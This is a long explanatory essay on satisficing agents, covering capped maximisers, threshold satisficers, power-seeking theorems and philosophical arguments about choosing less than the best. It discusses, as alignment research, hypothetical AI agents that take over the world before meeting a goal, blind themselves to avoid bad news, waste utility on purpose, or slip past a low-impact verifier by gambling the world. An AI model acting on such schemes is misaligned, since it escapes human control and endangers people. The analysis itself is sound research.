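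Bordley and LiCalzi explain attitudes to risk in the same way. If low targets seem the most likely, each extra dollar is less likely than the last to be the one that reaches the target, so the agent has diminishing returns and avoids risk. If the target is probably close to what the agent already has, the utility function is S-shaped. The agent is cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss, as people do in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk.

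The translation into utility works only if the target is statistically independent of the option, which is a different condition from the independence axiom. Suppose the agent needs 5 paperclips in a quiet week and 9 in a busy one, and the two kinds of week are equally likely. One machine makes 5 in quiet weeks and 9 in busy weeks, and a second machine does the reverse. Both give an even chance of 5 or 9, so any utility function that depends only on the number of paperclips gives them the same expected utility. But the first machine always meets the target, and the second meets it only half the time. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat ranking options by their chance of beating a benchmark as the more general method, and expected utility as the special case in which options and benchmark are independent.

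The condition matters for Simon's moving aspiration level, because an agent that raises its target when it sees a promising option has a target that depends on the option. Bordley and LiCalzi show that the agent can ignore some changes of this kind and keep using its old target. Suppose the target moves halfway from its old value towards whatever the option delivers. If the old target was 9 and the option delivers 12, the new target is 10.5, which 12 still meets. If the option delivers 8, the new target is 8.5, and 8 still falls short. The result is the same as with the old target in both cases. It could differ if the target rose in some other way, such as to match the best option the agent had seen.

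These results make a strong case that an agent can aim at "enough" and still satisfy every axiom. They also make it harder to use utility functions to tell satisficers from other agents. If no option can yield more than a billion paperclips, even the plain maximiser behaves like an agent whose target is equally likely to be any number from one to a billion. LiCalzi (2009) calls the target-based procedure "normatively and observationally equivalent" to expected utility, so nobody could tell from an agent's choices alone which it was using. However, *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions over several attributes cannot be translated into targets.

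Bordley and LiCalzi reserve the word "satisficer" for an agent that takes the first action that meets its target. They don't use it for their own agent, which compares all the actions to find the one with the best chance of meeting its target.

### Counting the paperclips again

An agent that wants the best possible chance of having enough may never stop trying to improve that chance. Armstrong objected that an agent with bounded utility would "obsessively count" the paperclips it already had. Suppose such an agent is 99.9% sure that it has made 9 paperclips, and has 8 if it is wrong. Its expected utility is 0.999 if its utility function is a step, or 8.999 if the function is capped. Counting again would let it find and replace a missing paperclip, and might raise its confidence to 99.99%. This adds 0.0009 to its expected utility on either scale. The gain is tiny, but nothing else the agent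 could do would add anything, so it counts again. A further count might raise its confidence to 99.999%.

Making spares has the same appeal. Suppose each paperclip has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, and only sound ones count towards the target of 9. If the agent makes 9 paperclips, the chance of having too few sound ones is about 8.6%. With 10 it is about 0.4%, with 11 about 0.016%, and with 12 about 0.0005%. Each spare reduces the risk by less than the one before, but the risk never reaches zero. If materials cost nothing, the agent will always want to make another, even though it wants only 9.

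One commenter asked about a utility function that falls after 9. That would discourage the agent from making too many spares, but the agent would then have two mistakes to guard against, having too few and having too many, and would recount to make sure it didn't have a tenth.

Another commenter suggested that an agent with modest aims might avoid trying to take over the world, because this would provoke opposition and could end in defeat. Asking someone for nine paperclips might be much safer. This is an advantage over the plain maximiser, which might accept a large risk of defeat for a much larger prize. But if the agent could gain more control over its surroundings without risk, the cap would give it no reason to hold back, and the last fraction of a per cent would give it a small reason to go ahead.

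A capped maximiser would gain nothing by going on if it could become completely certain that it had 9 paperclips and would keep them. So the worry doesn't show that capped utility is incoherent, or that every capped maximiser will count forever. But an agent in the real world is rarely entitled to complete certainty. Its utility function flattens out only in the number of paperclips, so it still gains from raising its chance of having enough, which can always rise a little further.

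### Wanting a moderate amount

Schmidtz would call a capped maximiser moderate, which is different from being a satisficer. Moderation concerns how much someone wants, while satisficing concerns how they go about getting it. Someone whose goal in life is to be a millionaire by thirty may satisfice by stopping once they have a million, even though that target isn't modest. Conversely, someone with modest wants may search hard for the best way to meet them.

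The agent that recounts its nine paperclips fits the second description, because it wants little but does everything it can to make sure it gets it. Schmidtz's distinction is therefore about behaviour as well as vocabulary. A search satisficer that judged a 99.9% chance good enough would stop there, while a capped maximiser would count again if doing so had no downside.

But people whose wants level off don't usually behave like this, partly because they want more than one thing. Schmidtz uses competition between goals to explain satisficing, and it can also explain why a capped maximiser would stop. Suppose an agent also needs staples, and its utility is the chance of having enough paperclips plus the chance of having enough staples. An hour of counting paperclips would raise the first chance from 99.9% to 99.99%. An hour at the staple machine would raise the second from 60% to 70%, which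 is worth about 111 times as much. The agent therefore switches to staples without needing a stopping rule.

To an observer, this looks a lot like satisficing, because the agent works on one good until it has about enough, then turns to another. A defender of capped utility can say that most people mean only this by having enough of something, and that it doesn't require anyone to turn down an option they prefer. The defence works well for people because they seldom run out of other things to want.

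It works less well for an agent with only a few goods, all of which level off. Once the chance of having enough staples has also reached 99.9%, another hour at the staple machine may add no more than another hour of counting, and the agent will divide its time between the two. More goods would postpone this, but if they all level off, the agent may end up checking them all. It could avoid this if it also wanted something that never levelled off, but it would then pursue that good like a plain maximiser.

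Valuing idle time can also make the agent stop counting. Suppose each recount takes an hour. If the agent values an idle hour at 0.001, it stops at 99.9%, because another recount would add only 0.0009. If it values an idle hour at only 0.0001, it makes that recount but not the next, which would add about 0.00009. If it places no value on idleness, it keeps counting.

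## Accepting any plan whose expected utility clears a threshold

A threshold satisficer can stop counting even if it places no value on idleness. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong describes one whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets its target. It doesn't need to become 99% sure, or to squeeze "every drop of utility" from the universe as a maximiser would.

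The agent accepts a plan if

E[U] ≥ t

where E[U] is the plan's expected utility and t is a fixed threshold. On the original menu, with t = 9, the expected utilities are 9 for S, 8 for M, 18 for G and 1,000 for L. S, G and L are all acceptable, and M is not. So the agent may take a one-in-a-million chance of a billion paperclips, but it may not take eight paperclips for certain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a practical reason to consider such a rule in *Other-izing*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment. Like Simon, he points out that an agent with limited computing power can't evaluate every possible action. But it might be able to examine a few plans and approve one whose expected utility is at least, say, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is much less demanding than maximising, though more demanding than Simon's main rule, which needed no probabilities.

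The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, so the threshold t has meaning only relative to a particular scale. If we doubled all the utilities, we would have to double t as well. Setting t amounts to choosing an option that is just good enough, such as 9 paperclips for certain, and the agent accepts anything it finds at least as good. A plain maximiser could have exactly the same preferences and differ only in always choosing the option it most prefers. This is why some critics think it makes no sense for an agent to settle for less utility than it could get.

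### Capping the average, or averaging what is capped

One commenter on Armstrong's post took his agent to be maximising min(E[n], 9), where n is the number of paperclips, but found it more intuitive to think of a satisficer as maximising E[min(n, 9)], as the capped maximiser does. The formulas differ only in whether the cap comes before or after averaging, but this matters a great deal for risky options.

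| Option | Average, then cap: min(E[n], 9) | Cap, then average: E[min(n, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| S: 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| M: 8 for certain | 8 | 8 |
| G: 90% chance of 20 | 9 | 8.1 |
| L: one-in-a-million chance of a billion | 9 | 0.000009 |

If the agent averages first, L's one-in-a-million chance of a billion paperclips gives an average of 1,000, which the cap then lowers to 9. If the agent caps first, the billion counts as only 9, so L is worth almost nothing. The commenter's own example was a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The average is 10, so Armstrong's agent would accept it.

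The threshold satisficer therefore has no protection against long shots. It may take L, although unlike the plain maximiser it does not have to.

No utility function for paperclips gives the same ranking as min(E[n], 9), because the ranking violates independence. S and L tie at 9. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the option it picks or nothing. S's average drops to 4.5, and L's drops to 500, which still counts as 9. The agent now prefers L, even though the same chance of nothing was added to both options.

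The forum post *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* asks whether some less obvious utility function would make a maximizer act like a satisficer. The poster knew of one but thought it uninteresting. It assigns 1 to any world in which the agent does what the satisficer would have done, and 0 to every other world. To write this function down, we need to know what the satisficer would do. A reply pointed out that we often don't, because the definition doesn't determine which option the agent takes when several are above the threshold.

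### A button and a spare minute

Armstrong gave an example of this problem in March 2015. An agent needs an expected utility of 0.5, and in one minute it will be able to press a button that makes a paperclip, which is worth 1. Any plan that includes pressing the button is therefore acceptable, whatever else the agent does. It could first write a giant Harry Potter fan fiction, ask people on Reddit for creative ways to press the button and use the best one, or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. Its acceptable plans also include turning itself into a maximiser, of paperclips or of something else.

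Armstrong pointed out that the definition of a satisficer doesn't require the agent to do only the minimum needed to reach its goal, although people tend to imagine satisficers that way. The threshold rules out plans that achieve too little, but it doesn't rule out any plan for doing too much.

Maximisers can also face ties, but a commenter on the 2011 post replied that a maximiser in the real world will rarely find several strategies exactly balanced. A threshold satisficer treats all acceptable plans as tied, however different they are. On the paperclip menu, whatever breaks the tie decides whether the agent gets nine paperclips or almost certainly gets none.

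The agent may also waste utility on purpose. Yudkowsky imagines that it has found a policy with an expected utility of 0.98, when its threshold is 0.95. It could then follow that policy most of the time and leave a small chance q of following a worthless one, with an expected utility of 0. The mixture is acceptable as long as

(1 − q) × 0.98 ≥ 0.95

so q can be as high as 1 − 0.95/0.98, or about 3%. Yudkowsky thinks we would be fairly disturbed to find an otherwise well-designed AI doing this. Three per cent may sound tolerable, but the figure depends on how far the good policy exceeds the threshold. L exceeds it by so much that the paperclip agent could take L with a probability of only 0.9%, and otherwise do nothing. The expected number of paperclips would be 0.009 × 1,000 = 9, which is acceptable, though the chance of getting any paperclips would be nine in a billion.

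The opposite problem arises if no plan reaches the threshold. If t is 2,000, none of the four options is acceptable, and the rule doesn't specify what the agent should do. Formulas that agree whenever some plan is good enough can disagree here. An agent that maximises min(E[U], t) will choose L, the option closest to the threshold, just as a plain maximiser would. Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, writes the satisficer's aim as g(E(U)), where g is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. All four options then score 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Simon's agent would lower its aspiration level or look for more options, but an agent with a fixed threshold can't lower it.

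If the agent takes G, its expected utility is 18 until it learns the result, and then becomes either 20 or 0. Under Armstrong's definition, the agent was only trying to be satisfied when it acted, so it has succeeded even if it gets nothing. We could instead require it to keep its expected utility above the threshold from then on. Armstrong had tried to design an agent like this and couldn't get it to work. He thought it would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as its expected utility was high enough, because then it could never receive bad news. With G, the agent could avoid the 10% risk of falling to 0 by not checking the result, which would keep its expected utility at 18.

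### Choosing at random

One way to complete the definition is to have the agent pick at random. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define a satisficer as an agent that has a finite set of available lotteries and picks uniformly at random from those whose expected utility is at least t. If no lottery reaches t, they set the probability of every choice to zero. On the paperclip menu, the agent would choose S, G and L with probability one third each.

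They then ask what such an agent tends to do if we know little about what it wants. In their example, from the video game Pac-Man, Pac-Man can either let a ghost kill him at once or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. There are six ways to assign the utilities, and each row of this table covers two.

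| Utility of death | Utilities of the two fruits | Chance of choosing death | Chance of choosing a fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two of the six assignments make a fruit more likely than death, and the other four make the two equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result of this kind. Suppose one set of options contains n copies of another, meaning that swapping the labels of outcomes can turn the smaller set into any of n separate parts of the larger one. Then, for any utility function, the relabellings that make the agent favour the larger set outnumber those that make it favour the smaller set by at least n to one. Here n is 2, because there are two fruits and one way to die.

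This is weaker than it sounds, because the count ignores ties. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the relabellings strictly favour the fruits under every decision rule in their comparison, but only one third do for this satisficer. If the threshold is 7 instead of 3, the agent accepts only the outcome worth 10, and the proportion is two thirds.

The average across all six assignments is more informative. The agent chooses a fruit two thirds of the time whether the threshold is 3, 7, or 0, where it accepts everything. As long as the agent can bring about each outcome for certain and accepts at least one, its average chance of choosing a fruit is the fraction of outcomes that are fruits. With 500 fruits, the average would be 500/501. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't make the agent more likely to die, on average.

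Turner and Tadepalli connect this with power because an agent usually has to stay alive and keep its options open to reach the larger set. They also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more game screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player leaves the first room, so an agent that picks a final screen at random will usually pick one outside it. Their satisficer picks its destination at random but is competent at getting there, whereas an agent pressing buttons at random wouldn't necessarily get out of the room. They compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning a steering wheel at random.

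They extend the result to any rule that chooses between lotteries using only their expected utilities. Designing a better threshold wouldn't avoid the result, and neither would deliberately picking the worst option. But they say their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power against human interests. The agent's goals might be good, or the way it makes decisions might not change when its utilities do.

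In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that counting relabellings can reveal much about how an agent will behave. His main target is an earlier theorem about optimal agents by Turner and colleagues, but he expects many of his objections to apply to the theorems that followed. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. If we add blackmailing and murdering her to his options, far more of the rearrangements favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

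A defender could reply that a person's values come from an upbringing that favours kindness, while we may be much less sure what values training will give an AI. Relabelling would then represent our ignorance. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad answers that human designers choose what to reward, so we need to know what is likely to happen given their choices. A theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgement. He grants that choosing well might be hard, but thinks this needs a separate argument.

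Thorstad also shows that counting can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose we replace the single state in which an agent is shut down with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most relabellings favour going there. If agents would go, we have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they would see that its states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

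This objection seems even more damaging to a satisficer that chooses at random. Suppose the nine paperclips from S can come in any of eight colours, and the agent counts each colour as a separate option. Eight of its ten acceptable options are now versions of S, so its chance of choosing S rises from one third to 80%, even though it doesn't care about colour. If L's paperclips came in eight colours instead, it would choose L 80% of the time. A maximiser that doesn't care about colour would make the same choice as before, though the colour of the paperclips might differ.

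*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney too represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a random utility function, but he finds that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals. The idea that power is useful for most goals is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. But Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so it always has a use for power that improves its best available plan, whereas a threshold satisficer that already has an acceptable plan doesn't need a better one.

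The case that a threshold satisficer would tend to seek power is fairly weak, and it depends on assuming that the agent picks at random. There is a much stronger case that a threshold alone won't stop the agent from seeking power, and it needs no theorem, since the agent with the button could take over the world before pressing it and still clear the threshold.

### Trying to define the minimum

Armstrong concluded that if we want a satisficer to do only the minimum, we have to specify this. He made several proposals for doing so, and a commenter made another.

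The simplest change is to add an upper limit. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between two numbers. With limits of 9 and 10, the paperclip agent would accept S and reject G and L, whose expected utilities are too high. But it could still take L with 0.9% probability and otherwise do nothing, because that plan's expected utility is exactly 9. Armstrong admits in *Agents that don't become maximisers* that such an agent could mix an extreme policy with an inefficient one. The same mixture satisfies the simplest type of goal in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, which introduces the work of the SatisfIA project. That goal requires the agent to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target.

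Another idea is to remove the agent's reason to do more. In *Anti-Pascaline satisficer*, Armstrong suggests that the capped maximiser could stop recounting its paperclips if it treated very small probabilities as zero. Once the chance of having fewer than ten paperclips was small enough, it would have no reason to go on. But he notes that it might make more paperclips anyway. More paperclips would do no good by its standards but also no harm, so the change replaces the capped maximiser's problem with the threshold satisficer's.

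In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong starts from the informal picture of an agent that achieves its goal without making huge changes to the world. He lists some signs of such an agent. Its existence should make little difference to other agents with all sorts of goals, and they should gain little by trading with it or by changing its goal to match theirs. It shouldn't make large changes for a small gain in utility. It should offer little help to an agent that wants to maximise the same utility, and little resistance to one that wants to minimise it.

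A commenter pointed out that an ordinary threshold satisficer fails the last of these tests. It may do very little while its expected utility is above the threshold, but if another agent starts destroying its paperclips, it will use everything it has to stop this. Armstrong agreed that he wanted to avoid this kind of behaviour. His solution was to let the threshold depend on how hard the goal is to achieve. People designing a satisficer already look at what is possible and how difficult it would be before deciding how much to ask for, and he wanted to automate that step too.

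Another commenter thought that a properly specified satisficer needs a way of scoring plans, a threshold, and an order in which to consider plans. The agent takes the first plan that reaches the threshold, so there are no ties to break. If it considers the paperclip options in the order M, L, S, G, it takes L. To make the agent well behaved, we order plans by effort and harmful side effects, starting with those that have the least. An agent that controls the light in a room would consider adjusting the curtains early on, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get that far. Formally, the agent minimises n(x) subject to u(x) being above the threshold, where n(x) measures the effort and side effects of plan x.

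This comes close to what people mean by doing the minimum, but the result depends mostly on what n(x) measures. If it measures only effort, we are relying on harmful plans taking more effort. As a third commenter noted, making ten paperclips and killing everyone might take only slightly more effort than making ten paperclips. If n(x) also measures harm, someone has to define harm. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein took up part of this task in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), where they look for a general definition of "low impact" that would keep even a powerful AI from changing the world extensively.

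Armstrong's most elaborate proposal doesn't require a list of what the agent should leave alone. In *Creating a satisficer* (2015), he imagines two agents, a designer and a verifier. The designer wants u, the utility that the satisficer should increase, to be high and v, some other utility, to be low. It can affect the world only by designing the satisficer. The verifier mainly wants v to be high but also cares slightly about u, and it can veto the design. The designer won't propose a satisficer that would raise v much, and the verifier won't approve one that would lower it much, so they can agree only on one that raises u and leaves v roughly unchanged. Because the designer doesn't know what v is, it has to design a satisficer that leaves almost everything as it was.

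The commenter jessicata worried that the satisficer could still destroy what people care about, if doing so didn't change the expected value of any v the designer had considered. Armstrong replied that killing everyone would have a large effect on v, because v would be much easier to maximise with no humans left to resist. jessicata then suggested that the satisficer could get around this by choosing some v and handing the world over at random to either an agent that maximises v or one that minimises it. With the right odds, the expected value of v would stay the same.

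Suppose v is the number of trees in the world, and without the satisficer there would be three trillion. An even chance of six trillion or none has the same expected value, so neither the designer nor the verifier would have any reason to object to it because of its effect on the trees, just as the threshold satisficer has no reason to reject L.

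## Knowingly taking less than the best, and the charge of incoherence

A threshold satisficer might take 9 paperclips when it could have had 12, but only because both meet its threshold. Some philosophers have defended a stranger agent, which ranks one option above another, could have either just as easily, and takes the lower one because it is good enough. Offered S, which yields 9 paperclips for certain, and T, which yields 12 for certain, this agent judges T better but takes S.

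The phrase "at no extra cost" matters because, if T took an hour longer to set up, a maximiser that valued its time might take S too. An agent that took S because it had overlooked T would only have made a mistake. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker excludes ignorance by considering only "transparent" situations, in which the agent knows exactly what its options are and how they rank. Waiting can be one of those options, so a house seller in a transparent situation knows how waiting for another offer compares with accepting the latest one.

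### Turning down a snack

The philosopher Michael Slote defended knowingly taking less than the best in a 1984 symposium with Philip Pettit, and at greater length in his book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In two of his examples, people do this without seeming irrational. One turns down a snack that would make them slightly better off, because they don't need it. The other sells a house for less than the highest price they could get.

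Slote supports these examples with an analogy to morality. Byron's *Introduction* to the essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004) explains the analogy with the case of a stranger in an emergency. Morality may require you to call 911, but it probably doesn't require you to risk your life. Risking it would be supererogatory, which means going beyond your duty. Slote suggests that rationality has similar limits, so we may decline to do what would be best for us.

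The hero risks death, which gives the rest of us a good reason to call 911 and do no more, whereas the snack is free. Tucker makes the related point that even if morality permits us to do less than the best, it may do so only when something counts against the best option.

Byron gives an example without such complications. He prefers Zinfandel to Shiraz and has a bottle of each. On Slote's view, he may open the Shiraz as long as it is satisfactory. Byron finds this puzzling because his preference is supposed to take account of all his reasons. If he were saving the Zinfandel for a guest, or felt like a change, he would not prefer to open it now. If he has weighed everything in favour of each bottle and still prefers the Zinfandel, it is hard to see how the Shiraz being satisfactory could be a reason to open it instead.

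### The argument from the meaning of utility

A commenter in the 2015 LessWrong exchange put the objection more bluntly. Utility already measures what an agent wants, so it is "nonsense" to talk about "not wanting more utility". Written out, the argument is:

1. Utility measures everything an agent wants, so if one option has more utility than another, the agent wants it more.
2. A satisficer turns down an option with more utility and takes one with less.
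3. Therefore a satisficer turns down what it wants more for what it wants less, and nothing else it wants can explain why.

The commenter's conclusion was that a definition of satisficing that starts from utility is somewhat incoherent.

Philosophers have made similar objections. In *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, Dreier (2004) argues, mainly from the foundations of decision theory, that rational satisficing is in danger of making no sense, because we can't say what counts as good for a chooser without already saying what the chooser should aim at. If "better" means "more worth aiming at", then someone who grants that an option is better has already granted that it is the one to aim at. Moral satisficing faces the same danger, but Dreier thinks it survives, and he explains the difference using the common-sense idea of acts beyond duty.

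Dreier adds that none of the usual examples has ever struck him as a case of rational satisficing. In one, Hannah is selling her house and can't wait indefinitely for bids. She decides to take the first bid above $200,000, and accepts $205,000 on the first day. A defender of maximising can agree that this is rational, since Hannah isn't choosing between $205,000 and a higher bid that she could have just as easily.

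According to Tucker, Pettit replied to Slote that we always have some reason to choose a better option over one that is merely good enough. This is weaker than the commenter's claim, because it allows that other reasons might outweigh this one. Byron made a different objection in a 1998 paper, where he defined satisficing as choosing means to one's end that are merely good enough. Someone who wants as much of a thing as possible frustrates their own end if they pick, for no further reason, a means that brings less of it.

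### Where the argument works

If "utility" has the preference sense, the first premise is true by definition and the third line follows from the first two. But the third line isn't a contradiction by itself. Showing incoherence also requires some link between what an agent prefers and what it chooses.

For economists who regard preferences as patterns of choice, the second premise can never be true. On their view, Slote's agent is impossible, and anyone who seems to be such an agent has been described with the wrong utility function.

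If a preference is instead a judgement that explains choices, the agent can exist, but it acts against its own judgement of what it wants most, all things considered. People sometimes do this, and Byron mentions being under a spell or in the grip of a passion, but remarks that these are hardly paradigms of rationality.

Byron does suggest a way out for Slote. Perhaps rationality imposes duties that require us to satisfy our preferences to some level, but not to do what we most prefer. Opening the Shiraz would then be rationally permissible. This keeps the definition of utility but rejects the link between preference and rational choice. Byron says someone would have to work out the details, and the hardest part is surely explaining where the permission comes from. In morality, other people make demands on us, and we can ask how much they are entitled to demand. When I choose between my own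 two bottles, the only demands come from my own preferences, and I prefer the Zinfandel.

The argument fails if the agent is turning down something on a goodness scale. If we replace "utility" with "money", the first premise becomes the claim that money measures everything an agent wants, which is false of almost everyone. Another comment in the 2015 thread describes an agent that earns a fixed sum for each paperclip. It might stop work early and go to the pub, turning down money but not utility. The same point applies to welfare, though less obviously, because I might not want the snack even if it would do me some good.

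Someone would need a further argument to show that I ought to want what would make me better off. Perhaps a rational person always wants this, but that is a substantial claim about how people should live, and nobody can establish it by defining a word.

The objection therefore affects the four kinds of satisficer differently. A capped maximiser never turns down utility, because a tenth paperclip would add none. A search satisficer that takes the first adequate option doesn't know how good the options it hasn't examined are. Simon's seller takes the higher of two offers made on the same day. The objection would apply to a searcher only if it had worked out that continuing to search was worth more to it and stopped anyway.

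A threshold satisficer is a direct target, since its definition starts from expected utility. If its utility is the number of paperclips and it takes S over L, it gives up 991 units of expected utility for no reason it would recognise. (S may look like the sensible choice to us, but only because few of us would value a billion of anything at a billion times the value of one.)

Its defenders could say that it has no preferences among acceptable plans, so it never turns down anything it prefers. This answers the charge, but the agent then ranks options by min(E[n], 9). We saw that such an agent violates independence, so no utility function for paperclips represents its preferences, and the quantity it averages is a goodness scale instead. The commenter who doubted that Armstrong's agent had a utility function in the ordinary sense was right about this version of it.

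The argument succeeds against Slote's agent if the agent prefers T to S, all things considered. It doesn't apply if the agent ranks T above S only in the sense that T has more paperclips or would make someone better off.

### Ideal preferences

In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong tried to separate utility from contentment. He told a critic that the utility function could represent the agent's ideal preferences, while its contentment was part of how it chose. Such an agent could rank worlds with more paperclips higher, without limit, and still stop at nine.

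The critic, who had made the comparison with the honest man, answered that an agent will treat anything outside its utility function as an imposed restriction and ignore it whenever it can.

This answer assumes that the utility function is what moves the agent. If contentment moves it instead, and the utility function only records how it would rank worlds in some ideal sense, then the agent has no motive to get around the restriction. Someone may sincerely think that her life would be better if she spoke Greek, for example, and never open a grammar book. But we would then hesitate to say that she wants to learn Greek more than she wants to spend her evenings as she does. Her ideal looks more like a goodness scale than a utility function, and the incoherence argument no longer applies. If she does want it more, all things considered, and could have it without giving anything up, then her case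 is like the Zinfandel example.

### Aiming at enough

Tucker thinks the two sides have partly been arguing about different things, because there are two ways of knowingly choosing less than the best. In what he calls motivated submaximisation, a person aims for as much of some good as possible but accepts less because of a countervailing consideration. In the other, the only one he calls "satisficing", a person aims only for enough.

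He describes four considerations that might lead someone to give way:

- There may be no best option. A genie offers you any level of wellbeing you like, with no upper limit, so whatever you pick, you could have picked more.
- You may have a special tie to someone. You might choose what is best for your family over what would do the most good for everyone.
- Two goods may have no common measure. To get the most of one, you accept less of the other.
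- The best option may violate somebody's rights.

In each case you could still want as much of the good as you can get, but you take less because of something else. Tucker's satisficer has no such reason. In a transparent situation, it aims to get at least a certain amount of a good, but not as much as it can, and it picks a lesser option because it knows that this option achieves that aim. It must also have the aim purely for its own sake. Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan pointed out in 1986 that someone might do best overall by making a habit of aiming at enough for its own sake. Tucker excludes this person, whose ultimate aim is still to get as much as possible.

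Tucker argues that, by this standard, most defences of satisficing, including Slote's book, are defences of something else. Slote says that we have a "standing reason" to choose the best, and that his moderate person does so if other things are equal. When this person turns down the snack, other things aren't equal, because not needing it is a reason to decline it. Tucker had earlier read Slote as a defender of true satisficing, but says he has changed his mind.

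This reading makes declining the snack easier to understand, but it also makes the example less radical. If not needing something is a separate reason to decline it, the person has weighed two considerations and acted on the weightier one. A maximiser whose utility function included both could do the same.

### Tucker's replies to three objections

Although Tucker finds no good argument in favour of satisficing in his strict sense, he thinks the three main objections to it also fail.

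The most common objection has two premises. The first is that we always have some reason to choose a better option over one that is good enough. The second is that when we have a reason to choose one option over another, we may go against that reason only if something counts against it. Since nothing counts against a satisficer's reason to choose the better option, its choice of the one that is good enough is never appropriate.

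Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He argues that a reason can require a choice or merely justify it. A reason that requires a choice makes it wrong to choose otherwise unless there is a countervailing consideration. A reason that merely justifies a choice makes it all right without making the alternative wrong. For example, the pain that an operation would cause requires me to refuse it unless, say, it would save my life, but the benefit of a snack may justify eating it without requiring me to.

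He then proposes a principle called Asymmetry. The fact that one option is better than another always justifies choosing the better one, but it requires that choice only if the worse one is not good enough. Suppose that 9 paperclips are good enough. Choosing M, which yields 8, over S would be wrong, but choosing S over T would be fine. The philosopher Shelly Kagan had found it "hard to imagine" a reason that justifies without requiring. Tucker replies that justifying and requiring are easy to tell apart, and that his opponents need to show that nothing can do one without the other.

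He is right that the second premise needs an argument, but Asymmetry has some odd results of its own. Tucker's usual example is an agent that takes a life with 9 million units of wellbeing when it could have had one unit more. Few people would care about the extra unit. But Asymmetry also allows the agent to turn down 900 million units, as long as 9 million is good enough, and it requires the agent to accept a single unit when that unit brings it up to the level. A defender could make the boundary vague, or let reasons weaken gradually above it, though either change would complicate the principle.

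In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, another chapter of the 2004 collection, Hurka finds satisficing much less appealing for objective values, such as developing one's talents, than for subjective ones. He thinks it implausible that gifted people have no further duty to develop their talents once they reach some fixed level of achievement. If anything, the duty seems stronger for people with more talent.

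In 2006 Ben Bradley raised another objection, that an agent who takes the lesser option when nothing favours it over the best does something "completely gratuitous". Tucker answers that the agent does have a reason. Nine million units of wellbeing are an excellent reason to choose a life that has them, and a reason to choose one option is also a reason not to choose the others. He compares this to a tie in which I can give 50 units of wellbeing to either Joe or Jack, and only the total matters. The same reason justifies either choice.

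The comparison doesn't quite meet Bradley's point. Joe and Jack are tied, so I need no reason to favour one over the other. Bradley asked why anyone would take 9 million units instead of 9 million and one, and the 9 million units can't explain this, because the better life has them too. Tucker accepts that the reason supports both options, which is how he distinguishes it from a countervailing consideration. But then Asymmetry alone has to make the lesser option permissible.

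Byron raises the last objection, that the satisficer chooses poor means to its own end. Tucker replies that this depends on the end. Taking 9 million units frustrates the ultimate aim of having as good a life as possible, but not the ultimate aim of having at least 9 million. Getting 9 million and one would also achieve the second aim, so someone with that aim could take either. Tucker adds that the objection is, if anything, more of a problem for someone who aims at the best and settles for less because of a countervailing consideration.

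This is a good reply, but it succeeds by changing what the agent wants. Tucker's satisficer, Suzy, "doesn't really care" about getting as much of the good as she can, and what she really wants is enough. If she has no use for the extra unit, she is indifferent between the two lives, and her utility is flat above 9 million. She turns down wellbeing but no utility, so she has the preferences of a capped maximiser. One can fairly ask whether anybody should be so indifferent to a better life, and Asymmetry is an answer. But if Suzy prefers the better life, all things considered, and still takes the other, Tucker's reply about her aims no longer defends her choice.

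### Enough for the sake of more

Many people who accept that satisficing is sensible would explain it without supposing that anyone knowingly takes less than they want. On Schmidtz's view, people settle for enough in one part of life because it helps them do better overall. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, describes a house seller who reasons this way as a local satisficer and a global maximiser. She settles for less money than she could get because she also wants peace of mind and time for other things.

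He lists two more ways a maximiser can approve of satisficing. Working out expected utilities takes effort, so a rule such as "take the first decent offer" may have the highest expected utility of any procedure she could follow. Her preferences may also have gaps, so she has no definite view about what a week of worry is worth in dollars.

The objection to such defences is that they still treat the best as the standard, since they hold that settling for enough is rational only because it leads to the best result overall. Byron describes a general way to make this point, which is to ask the satisficer what makes an option good enough and then add the answer to the account of what they want. For example, someone buys a car that is reliable, comfortable and stylish enough, but they also cared about the price and how long they spent looking. Once we count these, the car may turn out to be the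 best choice available to them.

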